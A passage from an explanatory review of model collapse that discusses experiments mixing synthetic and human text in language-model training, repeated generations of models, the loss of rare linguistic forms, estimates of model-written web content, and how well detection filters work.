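Li and Zou tested both orders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. They prompted DistilGPT-2, a small open model, with 32-token openings from the articles, generated 256 more tokens for each, and kept only the generated text. They then trained student models with 16 million parameters on up to 393 million tokens, of which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent were synthetic, and measured the loss on held-out articles.

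Every mixture gave a higher loss than real text alone, and the gap was largest at high shares of synthetic text. Training on synthetic text first reduced the gap, and at large budgets the loss came closer to that of real text alone. With the total budget fixed, however, it did not become lower.

These results agree with the theory, but they aren't strong evidence of a floor. When 90 percent of the text is synthetic, the longest run contains only about 39 million tokens of real text, a tenth of the baseline's amount. A student trained on so little real text would probably do worse even if the synthetic text did no harm. Training another student on only those 39 million tokens would show whether the synthetic text helped or hurt. The longest baseline run also goes through the articles about three times, whereas the theory assumes a single pass.

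The synthetic text was also sampled at a temperature of 1.5, so much of it was probably incoherent. In another experiment, Li and Zou varied the quality of the synthetic text. They trained student models on 25 to 200 million synthetic tokens, then on up to 50 million real ones.

| Synthetic text | Temperature | Effect on loss after the real stage |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.9 | Lower than with real text alone, and more so with more synthetic text |
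| Medium quality | 1.5 | Slightly lower with the larger synthetic budgets |
| Low quality | 4.0, with openings of only 4 tokens | Higher than with real text alone |

Here, adding synthetic text gave better results than using the same real text alone, but the students with added text trained on up to five times as many tokens in total. More passes over the real text might have produced some of the same gain. DistilGPT-2 had also been trained on a large collection of web pages, so distillation may have contributed.

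The image experiment fits the theory more closely. A weak network labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and student networks then trained on a mixture of its labels and the correct ones. The pictures were real whichever label they carried, as the theory assumes. When the two kinds of label were mixed at random, the loss quickly levelled off, at a higher value the larger the synthetic share. The loss kept falling when the students trained on the synthetic labels first and the correct ones afterwards.

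### Real text mixed with synthetic textbooks

A larger language experiment also found harm in a single round of mixing. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) mixed the synthetic textbook corpus Cosmopedia with Dolma, a corpus of mostly web pages with some code, papers, books and Wikipedia articles. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models for five passes over 8.4 billion tokens. In the table, RefinedWeb is a corpus of filtered web pages, the Pile column is a plain average over 22 parts of that collection, and the last column is the average accuracy on seven tests, including school science, common sense and reading.

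| Synthetic share | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Perplexity on RefinedWeb | Perplexity on The Pile | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.55 | 44.90 | 21.4 | 41.69 |
| 25% | 36.32 | 46.66 | 22.3 | 40.71 |
| 50% | 38.65 | 49.87 | 23.9 | 41.62 |
| 75% | 42.95 | 56.19 | 27.0 | 41.24 |
| 100% | 128.05 | 122.69 | 49.3 | 40.26 |

Perplexity rose with each increase in the share of synthetic text, most of all when the last quarter of real text was removed. Even a small amount of real text therefore prevents most of the damage. The effect also depends on the kind of text being predicted. With 25 percent synthetic text, perplexity was slightly lower than with real text alone on scientific papers from ArXiv (21.86 against 22.26) and PubMed Central (15.38 against 15.49). On the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages, it rose from 30.73 to 35.02, and with synthetic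 text alone it reached 129.75. English textbooks, whether written by people or models, do little to prepare a model to predict text in other languages.

Test scores barely follow perplexity. The average score is almost the same at 50 percent synthetic text as at 0, and synthetic text alone did best on ARC Easy's science questions, with 46.3 percent against 44.4. Reading comprehension on BoolQ held up in all the mixtures but fell from 61.0 to 54.5 with synthetic text alone. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall trend as a decline, but the evidence for a decline in the mixtures is weak.

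They repeated the experiment with OLMo models of 237 million parameters. With 25 percent synthetic text, perplexity was lower than with real text alone on three of seven test sets, higher on three and practically the same on one. The average test score was 33.7 with real text alone and 32.7 with synthetic text alone, a gap of little more than one standard error. However, these models seem badly undertrained. After 8.4 billion tokens of real text, the OLMo model had a perplexity of 187 on WikiText-103, while the GPT-2 model, with about half as many parameters, had a perplexity of 44 after the same number of tokens. A difference in tokenizers is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

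Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the narrowness of synthetic text. They measured the perplexity of individual documents with Llama 3 8B. It ranged from 1 to over 100 for human-written documents but was below 14 for nearly all the synthetic ones. Certain word pairs were also much more common in the synthetic corpus. Selecting the synthetic documents most similar to human text didn't help. On WikiText-103, the best of several filters still left perplexity about four times as high as training on real text did.

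Dolma and Cosmopedia differ in content as well as in who wrote them. Dolma contains forum posts, program code and legal pages, while Cosmopedia consists largely of explanations for learners. A corpus of textbooks written by people would also lack much of Dolma's variety. Without such a corpus for comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of using model-generated text from the effect of replacing varied text with textbooks.

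### Editing real text instead of replacing it

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to use a generator without losing the variety of human text. Their method, ToEdit, changes a few words in each real document.

1. Llama 3 8B reads the document once and calculates how probable each token was, given the text before it.
2. The program leaves every token with a probability below 99 percent as it is, which protects the rare and surprising words.
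3. For each of the others, it draws a new token from the model's eight most likely choices.

The method takes far less computation than generating text because the model processes the whole document at once instead of producing tokens one at a time. In one set of instructions, 12.5 percent of tokens were above the threshold.

Far fewer tokens should actually change. If the program draws from the model's ordinary probabilities, a token with a probability of at least 99 percent will come up again at least 99 times out of 100, so at most about one token in 800 would change. Yet in an example from Zhu and colleagues, "analyze the individual, non-repeated words elements present" becomes "quantify unique words". Replacing tokens one at a time can't shorten a phrase like this, so the published description of the method may be incomplete.

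The gains from editing are mostly small. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model trained from scratch on 6 billion tokens averaged 33.11 over eight tests with edited text and 32.75 with the original. In further training of the same kind of model on specialised text, editing raised the average from 38.83 to 40.89 in biomedicine, from 47.92 to 50.21 in finance and from 16.26 to 16.59 in mathematics. Llama 3 8B gained less than one point in both biomedicine and finance.

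Most of the biomedical gain came from one test, PubMedQA, where the score rose from 58.5 to 65.0. When Zhu and colleagues compared thresholds on biomedical text, the average score at the 99 percent threshold was only 38.69. If that comparison used the same OLMo model, the edited text did no better than the original. Editing so few tokens probably does little harm, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

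### Why other mixtures lower the loss

Other experiments found that mixing lowers the loss in a single round. Changing the assumptions of the worked case can explain much of this disagreement.

**Too little real data.** With few real examples, the error from noise is large, and synthetic examples can reduce it by more than the teacher's mistakes add. Suppose a student has 50 real examples, which give an error of 0.0100. Adding synthetic examples until they make up 25 percent lowers it to about 0.0088. With 500 real examples, the same share doubles the error, from 0.0010 to 0.0020. If the noise variance is the same in both kinds of data, the best share for $N$ real examples is approximately

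$$p^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2N\delta^2},$$

as long as this is below 1. It is 25 percent for 50 real examples and 2.5 percent for 500. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a similar U-shaped curve in a more general setting, where the best share depends on how far apart the real and synthetic distributions are. Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments: a little synthetic data lowered the loss when real data was scarce, and any amount raised it when real data was ample. The gains for students that would otherwise repeat a small corpus many times fit this explanation.

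The floor theory assumes that the test data has the same distribution as the real training data. When the distributions differ, adding some synthetic data can reduce the error. Suppose the test data has a slope of 0.9, halfway between the real data's slope and the teacher's. A student trained only on real data learns a slope of 1.0 and has an error of 0.005. With 30 percent synthetic data, it learns 0.94 and the error falls to 0.0008. With 90 percent, it learns 0.82 and the error rises to 0.0032. The experiments by Kang and colleagues resemble this case because much of their test text, like the rephrased pages, is more polished than the average web page.

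**Synthetic text that is cleaner than its source.** Rephrasing can remove menus, broken sentences and advertisements. In the regression, this corresponds to synthetic examples with less noise, which can speed up learning even when they replace real ones. The advantage is temporary, because the error from noise eventually disappears with or without synthetic examples, and only the teacher's mistakes remain. How long the advantage lasts depends on how faithful the rephrasing is.

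**Students that can tell the sources apart.** The regression student has one slope and no way to know where an example came from. A language model reads the beginning of a document before it predicts the rest, and a synthetic textbook seldom sounds like a forum post. The student can therefore learn to predict each in its own way. For a student with unlimited capacity and data, the cost of mixing has an exact upper limit. If $P(d)$ is the probability of a document $d$ among real documents and $Q(d)$ its probability among synthetic ones, a student that has learned the mixture perfectly gives the document the probability

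$$(1-p)\,P(d) + p\,Q(d) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,P(d).$$

If a student models the mixture perfectly, its loss on a whole real document is at most $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$ higher than that of a perfect student of real text, where $p$ is the synthetic share. At a share of 30 percent, this is 0.36, or 0.0004 per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. At 90 percent, it is 0.0023 per token. The extra loss per token is therefore almost zero, even if the synthetic documents are full of mistakes.

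In practice, student models have limited capacity, so they may still fail to distinguish synthetic text from real text. But the GPT-2 results suggest that they largely separate the two. Training on synthetic text alone raised the loss on WikiText-103 by 1.31 compared with training on real text. If the increase grew with the square of the synthetic share, it would be 0.33 at 50 percent and 0.74 at 75 percent. The actual increases were 0.11 and 0.22.

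A loss floor caused by synthetic text would raise $E$, the loss that remains with unlimited data, in the curves fitted to the Meta runs. The estimates of $E$ are too unstable to reveal a small increase.

### Where the studies still disagree

The sharpest conflict concerns textbook-style text. Kang and colleagues found that making it one third of the training mix lowered the loss after about 20 billion tokens, while Zhu and colleagues found that making it one quarter raised perplexity after 42 billion. Both tested on WikiText-103 and The Pile. The most likely reason for the conflict is that they used different real text. Zhu and colleagues used Dolma, which includes papers, books and Wikipedia, much like the test text, so replacing part of it does more harm than replacing part of the unfiltered web crawl that Kang and colleagues used. But Kang and colleagues' models also had eight times as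 many parameters and saw each document only once. Repeating their experiment with Dolma as the real text would show which difference matters.

Kang and colleagues regard their results as mixed evidence on model collapse. They saw no degradation from rephrased text at any scale they expect to be relevant, but their mixtures with textbook-style text behaved somewhat as collapse theory predicts. One likely reason is that rephrased text takes its facts from an existing document, whereas the facts in textbook-style text come from the model that generates it.

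The effect of model size is also unsettled. In the WikiText-103 experiments, Li and Zou compared students of 16, 30 and 51 million parameters at a 90 percent synthetic share. The larger students lost more from mixing, but mainly at small and medium budgets, whereas the theory predicts the clearest difference at large budgets. The larger studies described earlier also have conflicting results on whether bigger models tolerate high synthetic shares better. Bigger models might do so if they were better at distinguishing synthetic from real text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* reports that a rise of more than 50 percent in a model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, preceded a fall in accuracy.

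No experiment has yet measured the floor in a language model trained on human text. That would take a series of single-pass runs at a fixed synthetic share, each several times longer than the last, compared with runs on fresh real text and tested on held-out text from the same real corpus. If the gap in loss shrank towards zero, the synthetic text would only be slowing learning, but if it levelled off above zero, there would be a floor. In the GPT-2 experiment, the gap on WikiText-103 at a 25 percent share stayed at about 0.05 from the first pass to the fifth. But those students trained on the same text in every pass, and the one trained on the mixture had a quarter less real text, which could produce a lasting gap without any floor.

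## What happens when mixing is repeated over generations of models

A student trained on text from a single inaccurate generator can end up with a fixed error. If that student then generates the training text for another student, and so on, each model can also inherit the errors of the models before it. Developers rarely build such a chain on purpose, but one can form when people publish model-written text on the web and developers train new models on web pages.

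### How a rare word disappears

Suppose people continue a phrase with a particular word once in 1,000 times, and a model trained on 1,000 human examples of the phrase copies their word frequencies. The chance that the word is missing from those examples is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model trained only on this model's text can learn it. If the word occurs exactly once, the next model has the same 37 percent chance of losing it when trained on 1,000 examples from this model.

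The table shows the chance that the word has gone when each model trains on a fixed number of examples from its predecessor.

| Examples per model | After 1 model | After 5 models | After 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The word's average probability across many such chains stays at 1 in 1,000, because the chains that overuse it offset those that lose it. After ten models, each trained on 1,000 examples, the word is on average about six times as common in the surviving chains as in human text.

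Broad measures of variety barely change when rare words disappear. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process for a model that predicts the next word from counts. With $n$ examples per generation, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ shrinks on average by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each generation. With 1,000 examples, ten generations therefore reduce this chance by only about 1 percent, although a rare word has probably disappeared by then. Much later, only one word remains, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse.

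Real language models lose words and phrases less completely, because they never give a word a probability of exactly zero and they apply what they learn from one phrase to similar ones. But the relevant sample size is the number of examples for a given context, which can be small even in a huge corpus.

Low sampling temperatures speed up the loss by favouring likely words. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes the less likely word about 4 percent of the time. If each successor learns the word frequencies in its training text exactly and also samples at 0.7, the less likely word's share falls to about 1 percent and then 0.2 percent, even with unlimited examples.

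### The experiment published in *Nature*

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known language experiment in the work that named model collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new corpus, fine-tuned the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. The later models received no original text in one version of the experiment, while in a second version each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data and performance degraded only slightly. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the models in the second version made ten passes over their data instead of five.

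Even the results for models trained without the original text were less dramatic than the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that test perplexity first rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The later models also began to write text that the first model would never have produced.

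A similar loop can do far more damage. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on text sampled at a temperature of 0.8. After 15 generations, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 1,960. Adding a training term based on the model's own high-temperature samples halved that figure but didn't stop the model from getting worse.

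### Replacing old text or adding to it

These loops discard all or most of the old text at every step, whereas new text on the web normally adds to the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases, using a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama-style models with 12, 42 and 125 million, trained on TinyStories. Each model generated a corpus as large as the original. The next model started from random parameters and trained either on that corpus alone or on the original plus every corpus generated so far.

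Replacing the text raised the validation loss with each generation, for every model and at both sampling temperatures (0.3 and 1.0). With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more text, so the researchers added a control in which the corpus grew equally fast but contained only synthetic text. The loss still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation.

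TinyStories is itself synthetic, so the result shows only that a chain of small models can stay close to a fixed, rather uniform source, not that the models would preserve the much wider variety of human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that accumulation bounds the error in linear regression. Suppose every generation adds $T$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the model has $d$ parameters. After $n$ generations, the test error is

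$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \quad\text{with replacement, and}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \quad\text{with accumulation.}$$

With replacement, each model adds a new random error to all the earlier ones. With accumulation, the examples added in generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so their noise moves the fitted parameters by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of $1/i^2$ stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, for any number of generations. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

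| Generation | Replacement | Growing corpus, all synthetic | Accumulation with real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Even with accumulation, later models in this theory are up to 64 percent worse than the first. The theory also covers only random errors, which partly cancel out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates accelerate the decline, and a generator that samples at a low temperature is biased in every generation.

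Benati and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on three novels. With accumulation, validation loss rose by only 0.0001 per generation at a sampling temperature of 1, but by 0.0087 at 0.7, about 90 times as fast. This conflicts with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who saw no rise under accumulation on TinyStories, even at 0.3. The uniformity of TinyStories may explain the difference, since a low temperature removes less variety from text that has little to begin with. An experiment on varied human text at several temperatures would help test this explanation.

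### How much synthetic text the theory allows

Seddik and colleagues also ask how much synthetic text a model can take when each generation keeps the same $N$ real examples and adds $n$ from its predecessor. They bound the total difference between the word probabilities of the first model and those of generation $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^{(m)}-p^{(1)}\rVert_1 < \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{2}}\;G_n(s).$$

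Here $s$ is the vocabulary size, and $G_n(s)$ grows exponentially with $n$ as long as $n$ is somewhat smaller than the vocabulary. The bound doesn't depend on the generation, so the models can't drift away indefinitely. But it guarantees a small difference only if the amount of synthetic text is tiny. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a permitted difference of 0.1, on a scale where 2 means no overlap, the formula allows 4 synthetic examples with a million real ones and 15 with a billion.

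Seddik and colleagues conclude that synthetic text should be exponentially scarcer than real text. Their threshold is of little use for choosing a mixture, because it marks where the proof stops giving a guarantee, not where collapse begins. For example, if the 1,000 words are equally likely and each generation mixes a million real examples with a million synthetic ones, a direct calculation puts the long-run difference at only about 0.015.

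Real text that is new in each generation helps more than the same real text kept from the start. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a similar word-count model in which a share $\alpha$ of every new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. If the training sets are large and their size stays fixed, the squared error settles at

$$R_\infty \approx \frac{R_0}{1-(1-\alpha)^2},$$

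where $R_0$ is the error of the first model. With 10 percent fresh human text, the error ends up 5.3 times as high as the first model's, with 50 percent 1.3 times, and with 90 percent 1.01 times. Later models can't beat the first one at a fixed size. If the training sets keep growing, however, the error falls to zero for any constant share of fresh text. It can even do so when the human share slowly shrinks towards zero, provided that the sets grow fast enough.

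### What happens to language

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Yanzhu Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on their predecessors' output for tasks ranging from news summaries to stories. The models' output became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, most of all in tasks that call for creativity.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which forms disappear first. The study started with 50,000 passages from The Pile and ran ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and trained only on text from the previous generation, so damage could build up in the text but not in the parameters.

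One study tracked 50 types of sentence construction in English text. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of these constructions kept 32 percent of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions and emphatic sentences like "It was the bridge that closed", survived for 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures.

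Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7 percent. Rare forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten generations. German and Turkish also became more regular. People change language in a similar way in experiments where they learn it from one another in a chain, and the models lost irregular forms at a rate that closely followed a curve fitted to human data.

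A measure of how consistently similar meanings take similar sentence forms rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31. The measure also rose and then fell when the first corpus was artificial and completely regular, so the removal of irregularities from human text doesn't fully explain the early rise. A developer who tested only the first few generations could mistake this rise for an improvement.

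The experiment is a severe test because the researchers added no real text after the start. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely 5 percent of the probability at every step. That removes rare forms directly, so the losses don't measure the effect of finite samples alone. The fall in the Zipf exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 is also hard to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent by itself means that word frequencies have become more even.

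### Eight definitions and the dispute over realism

Part of the disagreement over model collapse is about the word. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions.

| What changes | Definitions in use |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; growth without limit over generations |
| The range of what models produce | Variety shrinks towards zero; whole types of content vanish or blur together; rare material disappears; models produce things that real data never contain |
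| The value of more data | The loss no longer falls with more data in the usual way |

Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, since the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers don't delete existing web text after training a model, and they have been using more computing power, larger corpora and better filters. In the word-count model, the number of generations before total collapse grows with the size of the corpus, so with realistic amounts of text, collapse would take trillions of generations. The researchers expect some rare material to disappear, but no catastrophic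 rise in loss.

They also criticise a reassuring result from Zhu and colleagues, who edit a few words in each real document and offer a proof that this avoids collapse over many generations. The proof assumes that the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion each generation, but in Zhu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment it fell only slightly.

Accumulation is less reassuring when developers can't train on all the text. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that if each model adds as much text as people originally wrote, the human share at generation $G$ is $1/G$. A model trained on a fixed amount of text then gets less human text each generation. Suppose a rare word appears in one of the original 1,000 examples and in none of nine synthetic sets of the same size. A random draw of 1,000 examples from the combined pool misses the word 90 percent of the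 time.

The average loss may still stay under control. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on a random part of the accumulated pool and the test loss appeared to stabilise. The word in this example also stays in the pool, so a later model can learn it again, which is impossible under replacement. Dilution is therefore a greater threat to rare material than to average perplexity. Larger budgets would reduce dilution. Sampling human text more often would too, but developers can do that only if they know which text is human.

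In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) accept much of this but argue that the reassurance depends on abundant data. Many languages have little human text, and collecting more is expensive. If speakers of these languages quickly adopt cheap text generators, the synthetic share of text could rise faster than in English. Their experiment is only suggestive. They added generated sentences in several languages to human ones and measured perplexity with GPT-2, a mainly English model. Perplexity changed the most for Swedish and Polish, although neither language is especially short of text.

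### How much of the web models now write

The latest measurement is from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimates that 24 percent of pages contained model-written or model-edited text in August 2026. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

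The share was 32.8 percent among pages only in English and 17.0 percent among pages with no English. This doesn't match Jarvis and colleagues' concern about small languages, but the non-English group also includes large languages such as German and Chinese, which could hide a different trend in small ones. Commercial sites had far more such text (29.5 percent of .com pages) than university or government sites (about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages). The share was 11.6 percent for the 1 in 100,000 web domains most central in the network of links, compared with 27.5 percent for the least central group.

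These figures count pages, not tokens, and include human writing that a model only revised. A developer who favours well-connected sites will probably end up with a smaller share of synthetic text than the archive has, but one who keeps any fluent page may not.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In a sample of English pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third. However, the Pew Research Center, which published the study, says that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

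Both teams used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for its errors. Correcting their 10 percent for 1 percent false alarms and 28 percent misses gives about 13 percent, still far below 32.8 percent. The detector would have to miss about 70 percent of AI pages at Bestvater and colleagues' settings to close the gap. That is possible, because they seem to have used a stricter cut-off, which flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only pages. Both studies show the share rising quickly, but its level is less certain than Visokay and colleagues' range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for their overall estimate suggests.

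### How well filtering works

Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 1 percent of human test documents. At that cut-off, it caught 72 percent of a test set of English text written entirely by models, but only 36 percent of model-written text in other languages. It also wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual web pages from before 2022. Repeated page templates seem to have caused many of these false alarms.

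Commercial detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. They agreed on 88.2 percent, but of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written.

Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for what such errors do to a corpus. If $\alpha$ is the human share, $e_1$ the share of human text the filter wrongly removes and $e_2$ the share of synthetic text it misses, the human share after filtering is

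$$\tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2}.$$

The table applies it to Visokay and colleagues' figures. We assume that the false-alarm rate for pages without English equals the 1 percent target.

| Pages | Synthetic before filtering | Human pages lost | Synthetic after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 28.5% | 9% |
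| No English | 17.0% | 1% | 12% |

The filter's value depends on how much text the developer has. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's fixed-size model, training on unfiltered English pages leads to a long-run error 12 percent higher than training on human text alone. Filtering reduces this excess to 2 percent if there are plenty of spare pages to replace the discarded ones. Without spare pages, filtering shrinks the corpus by 27 percent, and the smaller sample alone raises the error by 36 percent, which is worse than keeping the synthetic pages. The model understates the benefit of filtering because it leaves out systematic mistakes in synthetic text.

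A filter may also remove the rare material it is meant to protect. Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors could discard authentic but unusual language, and the high rate of false alarms on bilingual pages makes this plausible. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole sections of a corpus instead of single documents. In a small fine-tuning test, they found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, but a risk of harm from removing more text than was synthetic.

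Developers can also filter text by quality, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. In one version of their experiment, Guo, Wu and Yiu kept the 70 percent of generated passages that scored highest on question answering, consistency and summarisation. After ten generations, the match between meaning and sentence form was 0.48, compared with 0.31 without a filter and 0.33 when they kept a random 70 percent. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15.3 percent, because a filter can't restore a form that none of the generated passages contains.
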